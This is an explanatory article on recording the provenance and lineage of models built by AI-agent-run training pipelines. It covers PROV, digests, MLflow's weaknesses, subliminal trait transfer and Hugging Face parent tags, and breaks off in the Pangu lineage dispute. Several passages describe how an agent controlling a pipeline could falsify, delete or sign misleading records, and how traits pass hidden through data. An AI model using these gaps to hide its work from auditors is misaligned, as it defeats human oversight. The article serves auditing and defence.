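# Provenance and lineage records for automatically produced AI models

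## What has to be recorded when a pipeline makes a model

A provenance record describes where an AI model came from. It lists the data and code used to make the model, the training settings, any earlier model it was built from, and the tests run on the finished model. Makers of models could once supply much of this from memory, because a person had written the training code, started the job and looked at the scores. In an automated model pipeline, software writes or edits the training code, launches training runs, scores the results and picks the model to keep. AI agents, which are language models that call tools and act over many steps, run some of these pipelines, and the models they produce can reach people before anyone has examined how they were made.

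*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pipeline at YouTube, with two agents that run on Google's Gemini models. One runs every five minutes, proposes changes to the model that ranks videos, schedules training jobs and scores the candidates. The other runs once a day, ranks the accumulated candidates, trains the most promising for production and assigns live traffic to them. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the metrics at the end, so a model that no engineer has examined may rank videos for viewers in a live experiment. The team reports about a hundred experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten when engineers worked by hand.

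Other companies hand over less. At the Chinese company NetEase, agents search the literature, change the code, and train and score candidates for a recommendation feed, but engineers choose which ones enter live tests, and a review meeting decides on full release. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 1,586 completed evaluations in several months of logs, and nine launch reviews that documented gains. At Meta, an engineer can approve, change or stop the work at every stage boundary, according to *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026). The coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions, runs each new version through test suites and ships one as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) does not state whether a person approves each version. For general-purpose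 models, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds that automation has reached some parts of AI research while humans remain involved. Even where a person makes the final decision, they mostly see a finished package and its scores, and the hundreds of trials behind it are preserved only as records.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gave an early version of this picture. It argued that advanced AI would arrive as a widening range of services, each with a bounded task such as translation, and that one of these services would be the development of new services. Stable systems would build other stable systems, and improvement would happen across the whole research process, so no single machine would have to rewrite itself. Drexler expected basic research to need little human intervention, since its outputs need not affect the world directly, and applications to need strong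 human guidance. YouTube's pipeline, however, also automates much of the application side. Drexler also saw a safety advantage in the steps of development staying explicit and exposed, because people can know a component's development history even when they cannot read its internals. This advantage depends on someone recording that history.

### Provenance, lineage and audit

*PROV-DM* (2013), a general standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, objects and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering something. In a pipeline, this is an artifact, meaning any file that the pipeline uses or produces, such as a dataset, a script, a settings file, a table of test results, or a set of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

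A lineage graph joins these separate accounts by linking each artifact to the steps that used or produced it, so a reader can trace the artifact back to its ancestors or forward to its descendants. Experiment trackers, which many teams use to log training, record single runs, meaning individual executions of a training or evaluation job. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) says that a graph adds value through the relations it records among runs, datasets and intermediate products. Those relations let an outsider re-derive a multi-step result instead of, at best, rerunning the same scripts.

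In an after-the-fact audit, an auditor who did not watch the model being made examines it using what the pipeline left behind. The auditor may be a program. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a framework for AI-run research, includes audit agents that can read and search a project's files but cannot alter them or rerun the work. Any scripts these agents write go into a folder separate from the evidence.

A lineage record stores a claim, the results file and the check of one against the other as separate items with explicit links. An ordinary activity log only lists events in order of time, such as a prompt sent, a command run or a file saved. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) explain that such a log doesn't connect claims to their evidence. Suppose an agent writes in a paper that a new method raises accuracy by 4.2 percentage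 points, but the experiment's results show a smaller gain or none. A complete log contains the sentence somewhere in a generated text and the results behind a file path in some tool's output. Because the two aren't linked, a reader may have to go through hundreds of events to find the conflict.

Model training logs can have the same gap. A log may show that job 27 started at 14:02 and that a weights file appeared at 16:40, but not that the job made the file, so an auditor has to guess from the timing. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that teams can record the missing links in tags or file names, but such conventions are local and fragile. Logs are still useful as detailed evidence to support the graph.

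### The W3C PROV model

PROV gives these links a common vocabulary with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a dataset or a weights file. An activity, such as a training run, happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

The main relations have names in the past tense because they describe what happened, not what was planned. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and one entity *was derived from* another when the earlier one had some influence on the later one. An activity can use an entity without its output being derived from that entity. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the painting was not derived from it. Similarly,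 a training run might open a dataset and then filter out every row. Software that monitors a run can record which files it opened, so *used* is fairly easy to capture. Recording derivation requires a further judgement, and PROV does not specify how to make it.

Some less central parts of the standard matter a good deal when an AI agent runs the pipeline. An agent can act on behalf of another agent, so a record can link a software agent to the engineer or company that gave it the job. An agent can also be an entity with its own provenance, so the language model behind the software agent belongs in the graph. A plan is also an entity, and an auditor can compare it with the steps that followed. A set of provenance statements, called a bundle in PROV, can have provenance too, which shows who wrote the record and when.

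PROV is deliberately generic. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for keeping evidence of agent runs, builds on it but notes that it has no entity types specific to AI. Training also adds objects that ordinary data lineage never tracked, including hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) and evaluation metrics, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that most machine learning frameworks write provenance in proprietary formats, though converters to PROV exist for some. An auditor should therefore expect to convert records between formats.

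### Hashes and signatures

A record that names a dataset "chats_final" has little value if someone later changes the file and keeps the name. The usual remedy is to record the file's digest, a short fingerprint computed by a cryptographic hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 characters whether the input is one word or a set of weights that fills several disks. The same input always gives the same digest, and the slightest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to find two files with the same digest, such as a harmless dataset and a harmful one that could replace it.

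To check a file, the auditor recomputes its digest and compares it with the one in the record. A mismatch shows that the file differs from the one the pipeline recorded. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant with a tamper-evident notebook, notes that a match proves only that nothing has changed since the recording. A file that was already wrong when the pipeline recorded it will still match.

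Someone who can edit both the file and its record can replace them together, and the digests will still match. Digital signatures address this. The signer's software generates a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer publishes. The keys are long, mathematically related numbers, but working out the private one from the public one is infeasible. To sign a file, the software computes its digest and combines it with the private key to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can then check the signature. The check fails if even one byte of the file has changed or if another key made the signature.

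A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the contents are true or that the key's rightful owner signed them. The key's location therefore matters a great deal in an automated pipeline, because an agent that can reach the key can sign any account, true or false. An attestation combines the two tools, since it is a signed statement about an artifact that includes the artifact's digest.

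### A pipeline with 40 candidates

Suppose a company wants a model that answers customers' questions. Its pipeline starts from a parent model P, an existing model whose weights it will adjust, and two datasets. Dataset A holds the company's past conversations with customers, and dataset B holds sample answers from a supplier. With nobody watching, an AI agent writes 40 settings files, launches 40 training runs, and scores the 40 resulting candidates on a test set, and the pipeline releases candidate 27.

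In the notation that W3C provides for PROV, the part of the graph that concerns candidate 27 looks like this:

```
used(train27, parentP)
used(train27, datasetA)
used(train27, datasetB)
used(train27, trainingScript)
used(train27, settings27)
wasGeneratedBy(weights27, train27)

used(evaluate27, weights27)
used(evaluate27, testSet)
used(evaluate27, scoringScript)
wasGeneratedBy(scores27, evaluate27)
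```

Each of the other 39 candidates has the same ten links. One more step, the selection, used all 40 score files, the selection rule and the weights of candidate 27, and generated the released model. The record of this small search therefore contains 128 artifacts, 81 steps and 443 links.

The selection step is easy to leave out of the record because the released file may be identical to the one that training run 27 wrote. If it is left out, an auditor tracing back from the weights file finds one run and five inputs, but no evidence of the 39 other candidates. PROV allows one object to appear as several entities (W3C's example is a car in Boston and the same car after it is driven to Cambridge), so the record can treat "candidate 27 as trained" and "candidate 27 as released" as two nodes with the selection between them. A trace back from the released node then reaches every candidate.

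Real searches have more links than this, because the trials are not independent. The YouTube agents read the scores of earlier trials before they propose new ones, and in AutoLR an accepted candidate becomes the baseline for later experiments. If the agent in the example read the first 26 score files before writing the settings for run 27, those rejected candidates are among the ancestors of the released weights.

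A complete record of the example would hold roughly the following.

| Part of the record | Fields |
|---|---|
| Data | Digest, source and licence of A, B and the test set; any filtering |
| Parent model | Digest of P's weights; where the company got P; P's own record, if it has one |
| Code and environment | Exact versions of the scripts and libraries; hardware |
| Settings | Hyperparameters, random seed and the mix of A and B, for each run |
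| Runs | Start, end and outcome of each, with crashes and restarts |
| Agents | The AI agent's underlying model, its instructions and its harness (the program that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls); the person or account it acted for |
| Evaluation | All 40 score files, each with the digest of the candidate it belongs to |
| Selection | The rule, the time at which someone fixed it, the result, any human override |
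| The record itself | The program that wrote it, the time of writing, the key that signed it |

Working systems already keep much of this. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) commits its plans before the experiments that use them, records every human input by type, lists the SHA-256 hashes of its files, and supplies one program that regenerates the reported numbers without AI calls. Storage can be simple. *RoboLineage* (2026), which tracks successive versions of robot control models, uses ordinary files and hashes, and enters a correction as a new item that supersedes the old one.

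### What an auditor would ask

To find out what went into the model, the auditor follows the links backwards from the release to P, A, B and the scripts. The auditor can trace only as far back as the records go, so if P came without a history, that branch ends at P's digest.

*What else came from that dataset?* Suppose the supplier admits that some answers in B contain private information. The auditor can follow the graph forwards from B to all 40 candidates, to the release, and to any later model that took the release as its parent, provided that the later model's makers recorded the link. *NovaFabric* supports such searches as "blast-radius queries". They return models that may be affected, since a run may have used B without deriving anything from the rows that contain private information.

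To find out why a pipeline selected one model over the other candidates, an auditor needs the selection history as well as the model's ancestry. That history must include every candidate, its score and the selection rule. Yin and colleagues include "What was discarded?" among their audit questions and warn that negative results otherwise disappear from the record.

*Autonomous Research Agents* notes that provenance does not guarantee that the recorded graph is the graph that ran. If the pipeline trained on some third dataset but recorded B, every digest would still match and every signature would still verify. To catch this, the auditor needs evidence from outside the pipeline's own record, such as a repeat of the run or the observations of a separate program. *K-Dense BYOK* uses a separate program. It takes record-keeping away from the agent entirely and compares the working folder before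 and after each command to see what the command did.

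## How experiment trackers record a training run

Teams usually add calls to the training script that send data to an experiment tracker, which stores it. Few build a lineage graph by hand. MLflow, an open-source tracker started by the data company Databricks, is a common choice. Weights & Biases is a similar commercial service. DVC (Data Version Control) extends git to large data files. ML Metadata, a library from Google, stores a record of each step for pipeline systems such as Kubeflow.

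### What happens during a tracked run

The run begins when the script calls a start function. MLflow creates a record with its own identifier and a start time, and files it under an experiment, which is a group of related runs. A run can contain other runs. For the search described earlier, the company could open one run for the whole search and 40 child runs for the training jobs. MLflow calls the outer run the parent run, but this use of "parent" is unrelated to the parent model P.

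MLflow automatically fills in some tags (short text labels), including the user, the name of the script and, where relevant, the identifier of the Docker image, a packaged copy of the software environment. The most useful tag is the commit hash, which identifies one saved version of the code in git. MLflow records it when the code runs as a script or as a packaged project, but not when it runs in a notebook, an interactive document in which many researchers work.

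The script next sends the settings, each as a pair of text strings such as "learning_rate" and "0.00002". For several popular libraries, a single call to the autologging feature collects them. Custom training code has to explicitly log the random seed, a numerical setting that starts off the random choices in training. Repeating a run with the same seed can still give slightly different results because of the hardware.

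For each dataset that the script declares, MLflow stores a name, a source, a digest and sometimes a description of the columns. In the documentation's example, a table of 4,898 wines has the digest 2a1e42c4. Eight hexadecimal characters allow about 4.3 billion values, far fewer than the 64 characters of a SHA-256 digest. That is enough to reveal most accidental changes, but someone who wanted to substitute a different dataset could probably find one with the same digest by trying variations on an ordinary computer.

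During training, the script sends MLflow metrics such as the loss, which measures the model's error, and MLflow keeps every value. Each value has a step number and a timestamp, and the script can set both. Steps can be out of order or negative, and MLflow's documentation gives 1, 5, 75, -20 as a valid sequence. An auditor who reads the training curve is therefore relying on the script to have reported the values, their order and their timing correctly.

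The training script may save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that point, at intervals during the run. MLflow 3 gives each checkpoint its own identifier and can link a score to both the checkpoint and the dataset used to compute it. Older versions identified a model by its run and a file path, which made it harder to tell which of several checkpoints a score belonged to.

When a training run ends, MLflow records whether it finished, failed or was killed. It stores large files, such as weights, separately from the rest of the record. MLflow assigns the model an identifier that isn't computed from the weights, so the identifier would stay the same if someone replaced the file. A team that wants a digest of the output can have the training script compute and log one. DVC automatically computes digests of the files it tracks.

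The record of run 27 might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | 5d0c77e1... | MLflow |
| Parent run | customer-model-search | MLflow, if the script nested the run |
| User | pipeline-service | MLflow |
| Start, end, outcome | 14:02, 16:41, finished | MLflow |
| Code | train.py, commit 4b1d9e0 | MLflow, if the code is in git |
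| Environment | Docker image 83fa... | MLflow, if the run used one |
| Parent model | P, SHA-256 91ac... | Training script |
| Settings | Learning rate 0.00002; seed 1127; 70% A, 30% B | Training script |
| Dataset A | Digest 7c20e5b1; company storage | Script declares it, MLflow computes the digest |
| Dataset B | Digest e94d03aa; supplier's web address | Script declares it, MLflow computes the digest |
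| Loss | 2.31 at step 0; 1.12 at step 500; 0.94 at step 1,000 | Training script |
| Checkpoints | Steps 500 and 1,000 | Script saves them, MLflow assigns identifiers |
| Output | Candidate 27, SHA-256 c83f... | Training script |

The tracker records the entries in the lower half of the table only if someone writes code to send them. In this pipeline, the AI agent wrote that code and the settings files, and it may also have edited the script.

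### Joining runs into a graph

Two run records are linked when they refer to the same item. Databricks' *Track and compare models using MLflow Logged Models* describes how training runs produce models as outputs and evaluation runs take those models as inputs. If the training record for run 27 and a later evaluation record contain the same model identifier, software can trace the path from dataset to score without guessing from file names.

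Weights & Biases records a run's inputs and outputs as versioned artifacts. A script declares that it uses version 3 of dataset B and produces version 0 of a model, and the service links the two. ML Metadata stores artifacts, executions and the events that connect them, which correspond closely to PROV's entities, activities, and *used* and *was generated by* relations. With DVC, a team lists the inputs and outputs of each pipeline stage in a file. DVC writes their digests to a second file, and git tracks both files alongside the code.

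A company may use several of these systems at once. OpenLineage, an open standard for lineage messages, lets each of them report in a common format. A job sends an event when it starts and another when it finishes:

```
event     COMPLETE
run       train27
job       customer-models/train
inputs    datasetA, datasetB
outputs   weights27
```

A separate service collects the events and joins them wherever the output of one job has the same name as the input of another. If one job refers to a dataset by its cloud address and the next by the path of a local copy, the lineage graph will be missing the link between them. If a file changes but keeps its name, the service treats the old and new contents as the same dataset unless the event also includes a version.

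*MLflow2PROV* (Schlegel and Sattler, 2023) introduced a tool that converts existing records to the W3C's PROV format, combining a project's git history and MLflow records in one graph. An auditor could then trace candidate 27 to the commit its run used, and to whoever wrote that commit. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists several output formats for the tool and an example of loading the graph into Neo4j, a database designed for queries along links. The conversion saves a lot of work but adds no new observations, so if the script never declared dataset B, the PROV graph will lack it too.

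### What the record misses

A commit hash identifies the last version of the code committed to git. If an agent changes a line in train.py and launches the run without committing the change, the record names a version that the run didn't use. Weights & Biases reduces this problem by saving the differences between the working files and the last commit. However, this comparison normally leaves out new files that haven't been added to git, and an agent may create many of these, such as 40 settings files. A safer rule is for the pipeline to start a run only after it has committed everything.

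Dataset B comes from the supplier's web address, and the supplier may correct or replace the file later. A digest of the contents would reveal the change. However, MLflow lets a script record a remote dataset without reading it. In that case, MLflow computes the digest from only the name, source and column description, so the digest would stay the same even if the supplier replaced every row.

The digest for evaluation data has a different gap. MLflow's source code shows that, for a dataset of ten or more rows, the digest covers only the number of rows, the first five and the last five. Changing the 500th question in a test set of 1,000, or its correct answer, would not change the digest. This shortcut saves time on large tables, but an auditor who assumes the digest covers every row could wrongly conclude that two candidate models were tested on the same data. A separate SHA-256 digest of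 the whole file would show whether the data was the same.

Experiment trackers can miss manual changes made before the pipeline starts. If an engineer deletes some embarrassing conversations from dataset A in a spreadsheet, the tracker accurately records the shortened file but not the deletion. Databricks' *Log Inputs* warns that the recorded source may not reproduce the dataset if someone transformed the data before use. Pape, Knodel and Starke point out in *Documenting ML Experiments in HELIPORT* that trackers deal only with the machine-learning part of an experiment, and that much of the data's history lies outside it.

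Suppose a training run draws 70% of its examples from dataset A and 30% from dataset B. The training program mixes them as it runs and never saves the mixture to a file, so the record contains the two datasets and the ratio, but not which rows the model trained on or in what order. An auditor can sometimes reconstruct the mixture from the random seed and the exact code, if both were recorded and nothing else affected the sampling.

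Undeclared links are probably the hardest gap to notice, because the record looks complete without them. A script can open any file it has permission to read, but the tracker records this only if the script also makes a logging call. Some platforms capture reads automatically, but only through certain routes. For example, Anyscale, the company behind the Ray computing framework, captures lineage for data that a program reads or writes through Ray's own data functions, but not when the program opens the same file in the ordinary way. The tracker also doesn't link run 27 to any earlier scores that the agent read before choosing the settings, and shows only sibling runs.

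### Why entries are easy to change

MLflow protects recorded metrics and settings from being overwritten, but not tags. Databricks' *Log Batch*, part of the reference for the company's hosted version, states that new metric values are added to the earlier ones and that trying to change a setting causes an error. Tags, which include the commit hash, the user and the parent run, can change even after a run completes, according to Databricks' *Delete Tag*. MLflow reserves the names of these three tags for internal use, but this offers little assurance that their values haven't been changed. Databricks also documents how to override automatically filled fields, including the source name, in traces, which are MLflow's logs of individual AI calls.

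Metrics can mislead too, even though nobody can overwrite them. When a user fetches a run, Databricks returns only the value with the latest timestamp for each metric, and the script controls the timestamps. If a candidate scored 0.86 and the script later logs 0.93 under the same name, the summary shows only 0.93. The first score is still in the metric's history, which the auditor has to request separately.

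Deletion is a bigger problem for anyone counting candidates. According to Databricks' *Restore Run*, a request to restore a run gives the same error for a permanently deleted run as for one that never existed. If ten of the 40 child runs disappeared, the auditor would need outside evidence, such as the job scheduler's log or the compute bill, to know that any were missing.

By default, MLflow writes to a folder on the local machine, and anyone who can write to that folder can edit the record. A team can set up a shared server instead, but according to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, the server requires a login only if the administrator starts it with that option. Even then, the account that creates an experiment gets full control of it, including the right to delete its runs. An agent that sets up its own search under its own account can therefore delete the records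 of its failed runs.

MLflow's login system has also had security flaws. Zero Day Initiative (2026), a programme that buys and publishes security flaws, issued an advisory about administrator credentials built into MLflow. An update has since fixed the problem. OSV's *GHSA-75cm-x2w3-8mgf* (2026) lists another flaw, which let outsiders reach parts of the server without logging in and affected versions up to and including 3.9.0.

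These choices suit the tool's original purpose. MLflow describes its security defaults as safe for local development, and teams are expected to configure production servers explicitly. A researcher comparing their own experiments wants to rename things and clear out failed runs, and has no reason to forge a score. But a login only controls who can write to the database and does not sign the entries, so an outside auditor still has to trust whoever administers the server.

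### Recording single training examples

Suppose the supplier of dataset B identifies the 12 rows that contain private information. The run records show that all 40 runs used B. They don't show whether filtering removed those rows, or when the model trained on them.

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, January 2026) introduced FG-Trac, a system that keeps records on individual examples. FG-Trac adds logging code to the pipeline, and this code first replaces each person's identifier with its SHA-256 digest. It also records whether an example belongs to the training, validation or test set, and links training events to times and model versions. For models that combine several kinds of data, such as brain scans and patient details, the system can also log how much weight the model gave to each.

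The remaining log estimates how much each training example affected the model's answer on some other example. It uses an existing method, TracInCP, which compares gradients. The gradient of an example's loss shows how a small change in each weight would change the model's error on that example. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step that reduces the error on one tends to reduce it on the other. FG-Trac multiplies the two gradients together at each of several checkpoints and adds up the results:

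```
score(j → i) = Σ_c  ∇ℓ(θ_c, i) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, j)
```

Here j is the training example, i is the example whose answer the auditor wants to explain, θ_c is the model's weights at checkpoint c, and ℓ is the loss. A positive score means that training on j probably helped with i, and a negative score means it probably hurt. To save time, Chen and colleagues use only three checkpoints and only the gradients of the model's final layer. The score is therefore a rough estimate, unlike the entry that records which part of training used an example, which is a direct observation.

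Finally, FG-Trac combines the logs into a Merkle tree, a structure of nested digests, and publishes the top digest on a blockchain. Anyone who receives a log entry can check it against that digest.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and on two sets of brain scans.

| Dataset | Examples | Seconds per epoch without FG-Trac | With FG-Trac | Size of the logs |
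|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 9.31 | 9.47 | 1.2 GB |
| ABIDE (autism) | 871 | 0.53 | 1.31 | 1.1 GB |
| ADHD-200 | 582 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.5 GB |

The logging barely affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 76.4% without it and 76.2% with it. The effect on running time ranged from an increase of under 2% on the photographs to nearly three times the original on ADHD-200. Storage may be the larger obstacle, because the record of how the CIFAR-10 images were used is more than six times the size of the images, which take up about 184 MB uncompressed.

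The scores looked sensible in the one CIFAR-10 case the paper examines. A picture of a deer scored about 9 to 12 for other deer and about -1.6 for frogs, cats and horses. The system also recovered the full history of all 60,000 images, and every recomputed digest matched the published one. But nobody had tried to tamper with those logs, so the experiment tested only whether intact records pass the check.

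Hashing participant identifiers gives limited privacy protection, because anyone with a list of possible identifiers can hash each one and look for a match.

Chen and colleagues also exclude operators who bypass or suppress the logging before the system publishes its digest. This is a serious exclusion for an unattended pipeline, because the agent may control the code that contains the logging calls. None of the test models was a language model, and the computation needed for the scores grows with the number of weights and examples. A company that only wants to know whether the 12 rows entered training could keep the log of which examples the run used and leave out the scores, which account for most of the computation.

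### Artifacts and claims instead of tool calls

More detail doesn't always help an auditor, because the trace of an agent's model calls and tool calls can run to thousands of entries in a long search. Yin and colleagues argued in August 2026 that the basic unit of record for AI-run research should instead be the artifact, together with the claims that depend on it.

Their main reason is that many failures arise across several calls. Suppose the search in the example keeps producing near-copies of one candidate because that candidate exploits a quirk in the test set. Each call looks normal and the scores rise. Someone can find the problem only by looking at the candidates' ancestry and digests together with the test that scored them all.

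One proposal uses a small set of record types, starting with the artifacts and steps of an ordinary lineage graph. Each score is recorded with the artifact it belongs to and the version of the evaluator that produced it. Decisions to keep or reject a candidate are also recorded as events, as are human interventions.

This scheme also treats claims as artifacts, so the log keeps their history. If the score file contradicts a sentence in the release note for candidate 27, a checking program attaches the verdict "unsupported" to that sentence. If someone later corrects the note, the log keeps the old claim and its verdict beside the new claim. Redaction can hide an artifact's contents, but the log must still show that the artifact existed. MLflow does not meet this requirement for permanently deleted runs.

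The experiment tracker MLflow 3 can already link a score to one checkpoint and one dataset. Yin and colleagues propose adding their records on top of existing tools, with links to the tool-call trace for debugging the agent and exports to PROV and OpenLineage. A team could store the records in git. Yin and colleagues want a shared format so that an auditor could search two companies' records for all unsupported claims and get comparable results.

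The proposal is plausible, but it rests on argument and worked examples. Yin and colleagues suggest timing reviewers with and without such records, but report no results. They regard the right level of detail as the hardest open question, and recommend lightweight identifiers and digests for most artifacts, with full evidence links for selected claims. Somebody must still select those claims, and if the program that extracts claims from the release note misses a false sentence, the checker will not examine it.

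## Parent models and how lineage is recovered when it was not recorded

The company in the example downloaded its parent model, P, from another publisher. Its tracker recorded P's digest but nothing about where P came from. An auditor who wants to trace the lineage graph further back depends on what that publisher disclosed. If the publisher disclosed little, the remaining evidence is P's weights and outputs.

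### How one model descends from another

In fine-tuning, a pipeline copies the parent's weights and continues training on new data. All 40 runs in the example do this. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A method called LoRA uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, which the pipeline can later merge into those weights. The adapter's size depends on a setting called its rank.

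Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often as a weighted average at each position, and needs no training data. Pipelines also quantize models (store the weights less precisely) and prune them (remove some of the weights).

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs, often the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. The student may have a different architecture, and it receives none of the teacher's weights. Training on text that another model wrote is a looser connection, since the student receives only the finished text. A teacher can have an even smaller role, influencing which examples are in the dataset without writing any of them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes one such method, Logit-Linear Selection, in which a teacher scores existing examples and the student trains on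 those that agree with the teacher.

Not everyone counts all of these as ancestry. The networking company Cisco defines model provenance to include distillation but not training on synthetic text alone, according to *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026). If the supplier of dataset B had a language model write the sample answers, that model would not be an ancestor of candidate 27 under Cisco's definition. Research on subliminal learning gives a strong reason to record it anyway.

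### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output is unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats and think about them all the time, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and ask for its favourite animal. Often, the student names cats more than it did before fine-tuning.

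*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in the original number experiments removed between 23% and 38% of the replies, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect with code and written reasoning instead of numbers. It appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B they found it for only a few animals, including cats and pandas.

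Transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different models. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about models that share their starting weights. A simplified version goes as follows:

```
teacher's weights           θ₀ + Δ
gap between the outputs     f(θ₀ + Δ) − f(θ₀) ≈ JΔ
student's training step     s = η JᵀJΔ
overlap with Δ              s · Δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0
```

Here θ₀ is the shared starting point, and Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. J is how much each output changes when each weight changes, and η is the size of the training step. The student adjusts its weights to close the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. The last line is a square, so it cannot be negative, which means the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. This holds for any input, including lists of numbers. If the student starts from other weights,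 its J differs from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers one small step and does not predict how strong the trait will become.

An auditor could therefore read every row of dataset B, find nothing objectionable, and still be unable to rule out an inherited trait. The record would also have to identify the model that wrote B, include the instructions it was given, and state whether that model shares an ancestor with P.

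### Later experiments on inherited traits

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training with a rank-32 LoRA adapter on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4%. At rank 512 the figure was about 10%, and full fine-tuning removed the effect. When the experimenters left out the standard opening instruction used in training, the rank-32 student's figure fell to 12.9%.

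By contrast, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small research model. They also tested whether teacher and student need a shared starting point, by varying the starting weights, the order of the original training data and the architecture. The table gives the share of students that scored higher on the teacher's preferred animal than every comparison student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

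| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared start, at least in these models, but a shared start makes it much stronger. Transfer between unrelated pairs is usually weak, though the largest gain with different starting weights and data order was 61.1 points. Most of these experiments used small models and tested animal preferences, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

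Tang and colleagues also tried a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. An auditor who checked only the list of training datasets would miss the teacher.

While preparing these experiments, the team found a mistake in a published lineage. Some Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights had not been initialized with different random seeds, so the team had to train replacements.

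Vo and colleagues followed an owl preference through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The unmodified model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The team chose two of the three chains because their teachers' numbers passed the filter unusually often, so the preference might fade faster in other chains.

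When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as that of the owl-loving teachers. A behavioural test could therefore miss an inherited trait. The internal measurement relied on other teachers with the same trait, which an auditor looking for an unknown trait would not have.

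*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) presents a method for identifying a student's acquired traits from its LoRA adapter, without the training data. The method uses the base model to compute directions for individual words, so an auditor would still have to know which base model to use. The search should also cover related traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often move towards these as well as the teacher's own trait.

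Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that contamination also often survives in later versions of a self-modifying coding agent.

### How often publishers declare a parent

The largest public collection of models is on Hugging Face, where publishers can name a parent in an optional tag. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models on the site. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants, in a tree spanning five generations. Some trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

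In these trees, a child's model card, the page that describes it, was on average about half as long as its parent's. The child had a different licence from its parent in about 15% of some 320,000 parent-child pairs. These figures cover only declared relationships, and Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that many related models have no declared link.

Most models on the site have no declared parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a parent tag for 29.6% of 1.92 million models and a named training dataset for only 7.1%. *TensorDex* (2026) examined 2.75 million repositories in March 2026 and found lineage information for 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. Some of these models have no parent to declare, so the figures overstate the number of omissions by an unknown amount.

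The tags that do exist can be wrong. Users copy them from other repositories or edit them in ways that break the true lineage, according to *TensorDex*. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) filtered out models that listed themselves as their own parent, as well as parents it could not match to an entry, including generic names and local file paths. Companies that download a model may also leave gaps in its lineage, because businesses rarely record how they alter models, as Help Net Security reported in *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

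### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recounts the case. For each model, the group measured how widely the weights varied in one part of each layer, from the first layer to the last. The two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

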